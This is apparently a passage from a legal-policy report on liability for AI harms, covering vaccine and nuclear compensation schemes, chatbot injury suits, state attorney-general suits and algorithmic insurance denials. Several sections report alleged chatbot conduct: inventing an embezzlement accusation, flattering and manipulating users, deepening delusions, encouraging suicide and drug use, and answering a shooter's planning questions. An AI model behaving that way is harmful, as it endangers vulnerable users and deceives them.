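The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel* protected fully approved medical devices from most state injury claims. Galasso and Luo found that suits over these devices then fell relative to suits over high-risk devices cleared through a lighter process. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals increased more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones after the decision. Doctors also changed how they used devices, as one would expect if liability had shifted to them from manufacturers. The increase in approvals suggests that manufacturers noticed the new protection, but it doesn't show whether patients were better off. Some of the additional devices may have saved lives, and a cautious manufacturer would not have brought them to market.

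Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives more direct evidence on safety by studying what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for established devices. When the FDA moved simple products such as ventilator tubing into its least regulated class, manufacturers no longer had to seek clearance, but they also lost a legal defense based on having complied with FDA requirements. Serious adverse events fell, mostly among larger firms. Shavell's theory predicts this pattern, because a small firm can escape a large award through bankruptcy. Rogers found no detectable change in safety when the FDA deregulated more devices after that defense had already disappeared.

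He also studied devices such as soft contact lenses, which moved from the strictest review to a moderate one while keeping the legal defense. Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315 percent, and serious adverse events did not rise significantly.

This is some of the best evidence that liability can replace part of what a regulator does. But it concerns mature products, and their manufacturers already knew how those products could fail. Rogers warns that relaxing review too early, while companies are still discovering a product's dangers, can increase risk. AI models are closer to that early stage because a new version can fail in ways the old one did not.

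### Childhood vaccines

For a few products, Congress has limited lawsuits and provided another source of compensation. In the early 1980s, parents began suing over seizures and brain damage that they blamed on the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

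The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund, which now receives 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer. Applicants don't have to prove anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a stated time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays applicants' lawyers, even in many unsuccessful cases.

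By 2025 the fund had paid out more than $5 billion, and lawyers' fees were about a tenth of the awards. Manufacturers stayed in the market. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 act, and found that they were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. But Congress has never raised the two $250,000 limits, and many claims take years, although the act was meant to compensate people quickly.

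Some families also receive nothing. Hannah Bruesewitz developed seizures as a baby in 1992, after a dose of the whooping cough vaccine. The government removed her condition from the table a month before her parents applied, and they could not prove causation without the presumption. They sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars all such claims. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would now make manufacturers improve their designs as science advanced.

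A separate federal program covers Covid-19 vaccines and pays nothing for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. By 2025 it had compensated only a few dozen of more than 13,000 Covid-related claims. A fund that replaces lawsuits therefore compensates people only if its rules are reasonably generous.

Copying the vaccine fund for AI would be difficult. Doctors can list a vaccine's known side effects and count the doses, but a table of AI injuries would have to cover suicides, false accusations and emptied bank accounts, and would need a rule for when to presume that a chatbot caused them.

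### Nuclear power plants

In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of coverage for a nuclear plant, and companies refused to build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government coverage and limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Congress later made the industry pay instead of taxpayers. Operators now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, victims depend on Congress to provide more money.

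The act's largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost insurers about $71 million. The industry has never needed the shared second layer. A worse accident could exhaust it. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times what the American system could provide.

Each nuclear plant owner might have to pay for another's accident, so owners have a reason to watch one another. A few months after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance, partly because they also feared stricter regulation. A shared fund might similarly encourage large AI developers to check one another's safety work. But nuclear plants also have full-time federal inspectors and need a license to operate, which makes limiting lawsuits less risky.

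### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that the United States might be better off without product liability for many widely sold products. They saw limited benefits from it because companies already have reason to make such products safe: news of injuries hurts sales, and regulators can punish them. Many victims also have health insurance. Polinsky and Shavell found no convincing evidence in studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines that liability had made those products safer. They estimated that lawyers and administration cost about a dollar for every dollar victims receive, and that consumers pay for both through higher prices.

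The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that buyers can't avoid a danger they don't know about, and that lawsuits often uncover dangers companies have hidden from regulators. Health insurance doesn't replace a parent's income or compensate someone for a lifetime of pain. In their view, someone a company has wrongfully injured is also entitled to hold it to account, just as the victim of a battery can sue the attacker, so product liability shouldn't be judged only by its effects on safety and cost.

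Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI than for cars or drugs. They accepted that liability may be worthwhile where market forces and regulation are weak, and no American agency has to approve a chatbot before its release. Users may hear about a widely reported suicide, but they can't easily compare how often competing models give dangerous advice. The legal costs could also be higher, because the version of a model that harmed someone may no longer be running by the time an expert tries to examine it.

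## 2023 to 2026: injury suits against chatbot makers

The earliest suits over what chatbots write alleged damage to reputations. Suits over deaths began in 2024, and by October 2026 OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Very few have reached a decision on whether the company was at fault.

### A false accusation against Mark Walters

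In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed in Washington State. ChatGPT invented a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl doubted the answer, checked it and never published it.

Walters sued for libel. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Riehl knew the accusation was false and that its terms warned users about errors. A Georgia judge refused in January 2024, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), but that ruling concerned only the complaint. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

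The court reasoned that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. It also found that OpenAI had taken care to reduce false answers and had repeatedly warned users about them. The court said that making a company pay just because its system can make mistakes would be strict liability, and libel law requires fault. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, as Bar and Bench reports.

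Walters therefore lost because of how the court judged OpenAI's conduct, not because a legal barrier blocked his claim. But other courts need not follow the ruling, and his case was unusually weak because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger case on damages. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it says customers canceled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Meta settled within months, so no court decided whether it had been careless.

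### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, began using Character.AI in 2023, around his 14th birthday. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he withdrew from his family and spent hours talking to characters that posed as a therapist and as romantic partners. He became most attached to one modeled on a queen in *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he told this character he was coming home to her, it urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

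Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. Her lawyers describe the case as the country's first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company. Character Technologies based its motion to dismiss on the First Amendment and state tort law, not on Section 230.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the case continue. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its alleged design defects, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those alleged defects. She also let the negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She dismissed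 a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

A missing age check is clearly a matter of design rather than expression, because it would be a defect whatever the characters wrote. A decision to make characters sound human and affectionate is much harder to classify, because it is a design choice that reaches the user only as words. The exclusion for expression means little if every harmful sentence counts as the result of a design choice, but most of these suits fail if none does.

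The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because its users had a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that it could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling in its title, since Conway left the question open.

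A 1988 precedent favored the company. A California appeals court had rejected a suit by parents whose son killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs. But the songs were the same for every listener, while a chatbot tailors its replies to one person and what that person has just disclosed. Still, a person's interest in receiving information does not obviously depend on who or what wrote it. A rule that chatbot output is never speech would let a state punish a chatbot company for accurate answers about abortion or elections.

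Character Technologies asked for permission for an immediate appeal, and the free-speech group FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Conway refused, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review Conway's order. Plaintiffs can cite the order to persuade other judges, but Conway never ruled that the app was defective. The settlement doesn't show that it was, either, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

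Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, while the suit was pending. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company by then, so it is uncertain how much the lawsuit influenced the decision.

### Adam Raine and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about wanting to die. He killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death.

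OpenAI answered in November that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI's terms forbade him to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission or to get around its safeguards, and the company said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits accuse the company of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself. The estate claims that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions and directed them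 at her (Fortune, 2025).

Later suits cover more kinds of harm:

- A California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).
- The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, say it acted as his "drug coach" (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026)).
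- A Florida pastor says its medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say it designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

California can assign similar suits from different counties to one judge to avoid conflicting rulings on the same questions. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits, including those of the Raines and Adams's estate, and recommended San Francisco as the site. OpenAI supported the request and those two plaintiffs opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Murphy also paused all disputes over whether the complaints stated valid claims until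 the new judge took over. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in October 2026 and expect them to join the coordinated proceeding. One of the four concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

The proceeding does not appear to have produced a ruling on OpenAI's main defenses by early December 2026. Rulings elsewhere have mostly been procedural. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that case because of the state suit over his mother's death. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state suit would settle everything in the federal one. Courthouse News reports that he also accused OpenAI of having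 "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law" on when federal courts should defer to state courts.

The same month, a San Francisco judge issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend, and to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order was meant to prevent harm while her case continued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended the account a day before she sued. The logs may matter more to her than an early legal victory would, since they are the main evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to him.

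No jury seems to have decided a case over a chatbot's conversations. The nearest verdict, against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, concerned features such as endless scrolling, not text generated by a company's model.

### The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS, she says Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

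OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly describes the answers as neutral information given in reply to questions that showed no obvious intent to kill. Many students want to know when the union is crowded, but ChatGPT also reportedly told the gunman that a shooting gets more attention if it involves several children. A court could ask whether OpenAI should have considered such questions together.

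Joshi has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her best precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a murderer had followed a book of instructions for contract killers. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a suit by the victims' families. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has conceded no such intent, and a company that answers billions of questions automatically will seldom have any intent about a particular one.

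Foreseeability is easier to argue in the suits over the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not report her. They filed seven of their suits in San Francisco in April (Michigan Public (2026)). The province has also sued.

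OpenAI moved to dismiss the suits on December 7, 2026. It denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but the families could also cite them as evidence of how many warnings OpenAI had. Days earlier, a judge had refused to seal her conversations entirely and allowed only narrow redactions, so the public may be able to check both sides' descriptions.

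### Duty when someone else commits the crime

People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from hurting someone. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman, and two months later he did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argues that it was not treating Van Rootselaar and that she had named no particular victim.

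The general rule covers people who merely fail to help, but someone whose own conduct increases the danger owes the ordinary duty of care. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest.

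The families therefore have a stronger argument if they claim that ChatGPT made an attack more likely, rather than that OpenAI should have called the police. OpenAI looks more like the radio station if ChatGPT helped with a plan or encouraged a delusion. If ChatGPT refused everything that mattered, the families can only fault OpenAI for failing to report, and OpenAI's argument about therapists becomes strong. The chat logs may show which of these happened.

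The woman in the stalking case also claims negligent entrustment, which is the claim someone could face for lending a car to a drunk friend. She argues that OpenAI should not give or restore access to people it knows, or should know, are likely to use ChatGPT to harm others (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). This claim suits cases where the company has already flagged the user, but it would not help Joshi much if OpenAI knew nothing about Ikner.

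A broad duty to report would lead companies afraid of lawsuits to send police the conversations of novelists, frightened people and angry teenagers, and some people in trouble would stop confiding in anyone. A court could limit the duty to threats that a company's staff had reviewed and found credible, but that would give companies a reason to review fewer threats.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

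Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, as a jail or hospital does, or had caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse. Many courts now ask whether the suicide was foreseeable.

Much depends on what the plaintiffs say ChatGPT did. If it worsened a user's delusions until he could no longer judge what he was doing, the older exception may apply. If it failed to help someone who was already suicidal, OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A young man had killed himself after his church's pastors counseled him, and his parents said the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no such duty. It worried that imposing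 one would discourage people from offering help.

But *Nally* concerned a failure to refer someone, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively helped their son. The worry about discouraging volunteers is also weaker for a company that sells subscriptions and can change its model's behavior for every user at once.

The suits over medical advice mostly avoid this problem, because the pastor wanted to get well. Their difficulty is that the harm came from the content of the advice, much as it did with the mushroom guide in *Winter*. The pastor can point out that Putnam neither wrote nor edited that book, whereas OpenAI's model composed the answers he followed.

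### Proving a safer design

States differ on what a plaintiff must show to prove a design defective. A Texas statute requires plaintiffs to prove that a safer alternative design existed. California is easier on plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines can also argue under the consumer-expectation test that ordinary parents do not expect a homework tool to help a child die.

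Their complaint proposes an alternative that doesn't require retraining the model. It alleges that OpenAI could already identify and stop dangerous conversations, send users to crisis services and flag messages for human review, and that the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Evidence that a company already uses a safeguard for another purpose counters the objection that the safeguard was impractical.

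The benefits and harms of flagging a conversation depend on what happens next. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. If a detector caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake. Showing a crisis-line number to those 8 million would barely inconvenience them, so a design without that step would be hard to defend. But cutting them all off or calling the police would do real harm.

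Complaints about the model's personality are harder to prove. The coordinated suits object to its flattery, its human mannerisms and a memory that stores intimate details. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, so plaintiffs can argue that a safer version existed. They must still show that this version would probably have prevented the death in question. An expert could replay the logged conversation 1,000 times on each version. If the original gave a dangerous reply in 300 runs and the alternative in 20, that would be good evidence of a difference in design, but the user might have turned to something else after a safer reply.

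### The user's misuse

OpenAI argues in the Raine case that its terms prohibited what Adam did, but that alone is unlikely to be a complete defense. In most states, misuse defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers often ignore rules, and evasion of a safeguard becomes more foreseeable as more people do it.

Misuse can still reduce the award. California juries compare the fault of everyone involved, even in strict-liability cases, and a dead person's share of the fault reduces what the family receives. If a jury set the Raines' loss at $10 million and found Adam 30 percent responsible, OpenAI would owe at most $7 million. The jury would hold Adam to the standard expected of someone his age. Suzanne Adams did not misuse the chatbot, so her estate's case is simpler on this point, but it still faces the problem of her son's crime.

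### Why state attorneys general have an easier case

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026)). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

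The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe, especially to parents, while knowing of serious dangers. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite encouragement of suicide and violence, bad medical advice, and the collection of children's data. Iowa has added a claim over the testing of autonomous agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it already offers parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

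Several barriers that stop private plaintiffs don't apply to suits by state attorneys general. A state never accepted ChatGPT's terms, so the arbitration clause and class waiver don't bind it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that reasoning to a federal agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), even though the agency was suing on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. Consumer-protection statutes expressly let attorneys general sue, so they don't need a private right of action.

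States also have less to prove. Arizona's statute forbids deceptive statements in selling a product, whether or not they misled or harmed anyone. The state can win without showing that ChatGPT caused a suicide, that OpenAI should have predicted a crime or that a safer model existed. The economic-loss rule and the limits on claims for distress do not apply, because the state is not suing in tort. Arizona can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 parents who saw a false safety claim, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, though a judge could impose much less.

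States' suits still face other defenses. Congress can preempt them, as it can private suits. The First Amendment protects accurate statements and opinions about safety, though not misleading advertising. Section 230 also applies to civil suits by states, but only over content that someone else provided, so it doesn't protect a company's own promises about its product. OpenAI may do better by arguing that phrases such as "trustworthy and reliable" are too vague to be false.

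Court-ordered changes may prove harder to win than penalties. In September, Florida asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. That order would reach far beyond Florida. It would also leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue, and the New Mexico judge refused to order changes to Meta's feeds because of the same kind of unfairness. Civil penalties generally go to the state. A state can also seek money for consumers, but usually to refund what they paid for the product, so Adam Raine's parents would still need their own suit to recover for his death.

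## 2019 to 2026: claims that met several barriers at once

The families suing OpenAI rely mainly on state law, and no federal agency approved the product they blame. Patients who say an insurer used an algorithm to deny them care are in a weaker position, because federal statutes govern most of their health plans and allow few state claims.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, cover medically necessary care after a serious illness or injury, including nursing home stays. In November 2023, patients and the estates of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that a program called nH Predict, not doctors, decided how much care the company would cover. The program estimates how much care a patient needs by comparing the patient with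 similar ones. The plaintiffs say that employees had to follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs, and that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed.

UnitedHealth told the court it had not used nH Predict. But a Senate subcommittee found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

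The patients' first barrier was exhaustion, a Medicare Act rule that normally requires patients to complete four levels of appeal outside the courts before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so, but Judge John Tunheim excused them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that came near the final stage, which, if true, would mean hardly anyone could finish the process. Patients suing Humana over the same program describe a similar tactic, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) in that case.

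Preemption was a bigger obstacle, and Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because of it, including one for denying coverage in bad faith and three under state statutes. The Medicare Act says that federal standards for these plans "supersede any State law or regulation", except laws on licensing and solvency. UnitedHealth's patients relied on the boat-propeller case, in which the Supreme Court had held that the phrase "a law or regulation" did not cover injury suits. Tunheim thought the Medicare clause was broader, because it says "any" and the act has no savings clause for such suits. To decide the five claims, he would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth made its coverage decisions reasonably, which federal rules already govern.

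The other two claims, for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith, survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians made decisions about their care. A court can compare that promise with what happened without deciding what Medicare should cover. If the documents had mentioned the software, these claims would probably have failed too.

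It is unclear how much money the contract claims could bring. Contract damages ordinarily don't cover pain or death. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients propose two measures of loss: the extra premium that members paid for a plan that promised decisions by doctors, and compensation for the broken promises themselves. According to a filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2023), UnitedHealth says the only possible measure is the value of the denied care, and that calculating it would require the court to decide what Medicare covers.

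Suppose a patient paid $15,000 for a month in a nursing home after a denial, and the promise of a doctor's decision was worth $10 a month to her. Her overpayment after two years in the plan would be $240, a small fraction of the nursing home bill. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard Medicare premium, which makes any overpayment harder to show.

UnitedHealth has since added another defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing over a price that a company has filed with its regulator. Insurers submit their Medicare Advantage bids to the federal Medicare agency. The patients objected that the defense came more than a year after the deadline, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add it on September 1, 2026, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). If the defense succeeds, the patients could lose the overpayment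 measure and be left with only the measure that UnitedHealth says the Medicare Act forbids.

These suits are difficult even when they don't involve AI. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading older people in its marketing, again because of preemption, as Hilton (2026) reports in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*.

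### Cigna and the federal benefits law

Most Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most of those plans. Members can sue for benefits the plan owes them or for "appropriate equitable relief", which mostly means court orders. They usually cannot recover damages for harm to their health caused by a denial.

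The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004). Juan Davila had a severe reaction to a painkiller he took because Aetna would not pay for the one his doctor prescribed. Ruby Calad left the hospital after surgery when a Cigna nurse refused to approve a longer stay, and had to return with complications. Both sued under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions. The Court unanimously held that ERISA displaced their claims, even though they had suffered bodily injury, which gets a plaintiff past the economic-loss rule.

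The current suit against Cigna concerns PxDx, an algorithm that checks whether the diagnosis on a bill matches the procedure. The complaint relies on a ProPublica article reporting that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputes the figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it describes PxDx as a way to approve valid claims faster and says that medical directors sign off on the denials.

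In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claims that three of the six plaintiffs had brought over Cigna's algorithm. He found that they lacked standing, which requires that a plaintiff's injury come from the conduct she complains about. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial generates a particular letter and that these three had no such letters, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients in other cases have also struggled to prove that an algorithm handled their claims. A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, lost two of his claims because he sued too late. In 2016 he had received a letter mentioning PxDx, but he says he learned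 what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article.

All six lost their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the care. Drozd let them try again, but they chose to continue the case without that claim.

Two claims survived for some of the plaintiffs. In the first, they allege that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA by letting an algorithm decide what was medically necessary, when its policies said a medical director would. Cigna argued that a director did decide. Drozd was not persuaded that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The second claim relies on a California law that lets only a licensed professional deny care as unnecessary. ERISA normally displaces state rules on how plans handle claims, but its savings clause preserves laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd held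 that the California law was one of these.

The Supreme Court held in 1990 that states cannot use that savings clause to regulate plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover most workers with employer insurance. A worker in such a plan would have only the ERISA claim.

On the fiduciary claim, Drozd has so far held only that the plaintiffs may seek an injunction, which would change how Cigna handles future claims. He did not decide whether they could also recover money. California's unfair-competition law lets a court order a company to return money but not to pay damages. If the average denied bill were $300 (an invented figure), 300,000 denials would total $90 million, and an injunction would return none of it. Cigna replies that doctors in its network usually may not bill patients for denied services, so many members lost nothing. Only two named plaintiffs remained by August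 2026. Under the schedule both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can be a class action.

### Naibel Benavides and Tesla

In April 2019 Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a T-junction and hit them, killing her and seriously injuring him. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

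In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set the victims' losses at about $129 million and found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

*Benavides v. Tesla* faced few of the barriers that stopped the patients. The victims had never agreed to Tesla's terms, so no arbitration clause bound them. They suffered physical harm, a car is plainly a product, and no federal rule specified how Autopilot had to work. The jury therefore decided the case on what Tesla and McGee had done, and it rejected Tesla's argument that McGee alone was to blame because he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

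Florida's several-only liability rule, a limit from the tort-reform era, did apply. Under it, each party owes only its own share of the compensatory damages. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and the other $86 million was the share of McGee, who had already settled. Without the punitive award, the victims would have collected only a third of their losses from Tesla.

### 200,000 clients who lose $400 each

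Suppose an automated investment adviser puts 200,000 clients into unsuitable funds because of an error in its risk model. Each client loses $400, for a total of $80 million. The firm's website said its engineers tested the model every week, but they had stopped doing so. Its contract requires individual arbitration and contains a class waiver.

A product liability claim fails because the clients lost only money. A court might also decide that investment advice is a service rather than a product, whether a person or software gives it.

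A class action under state law faces two barriers, SLUSA and the class waiver. If the clients complain about the false statement on the website, SLUSA probably bars the suit, as it did for Schwab's clients. They could instead allege only careless advice. SLUSA should not cover that claim, and many states let clients sue a professional adviser for financial loss despite the economic-loss rule. But the class waiver would still require each client to arbitrate alone. The result would differ if the firm were a stockbroker, because the brokerage industry's own regulator forbids its members to use such waivers to keep customers' class actions out of court.

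A federal fraud claim fits the website statement better. The clients bought securities, so the rule against suits by holders does not bar their claim. They would have to show that the firm knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the untested model caused their losses. An honest mistake in the code would not be enough. Even a strong claim could end up in individual arbitration, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that investors can be bound to arbitrate claims under Rule 10b-5.

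Under the Advisers Act, the clients could at most cancel their contracts and get their fees back. If each had paid $60, the refunds would cover $12 million of the $80 million, and the class waiver would apply to these claims too.

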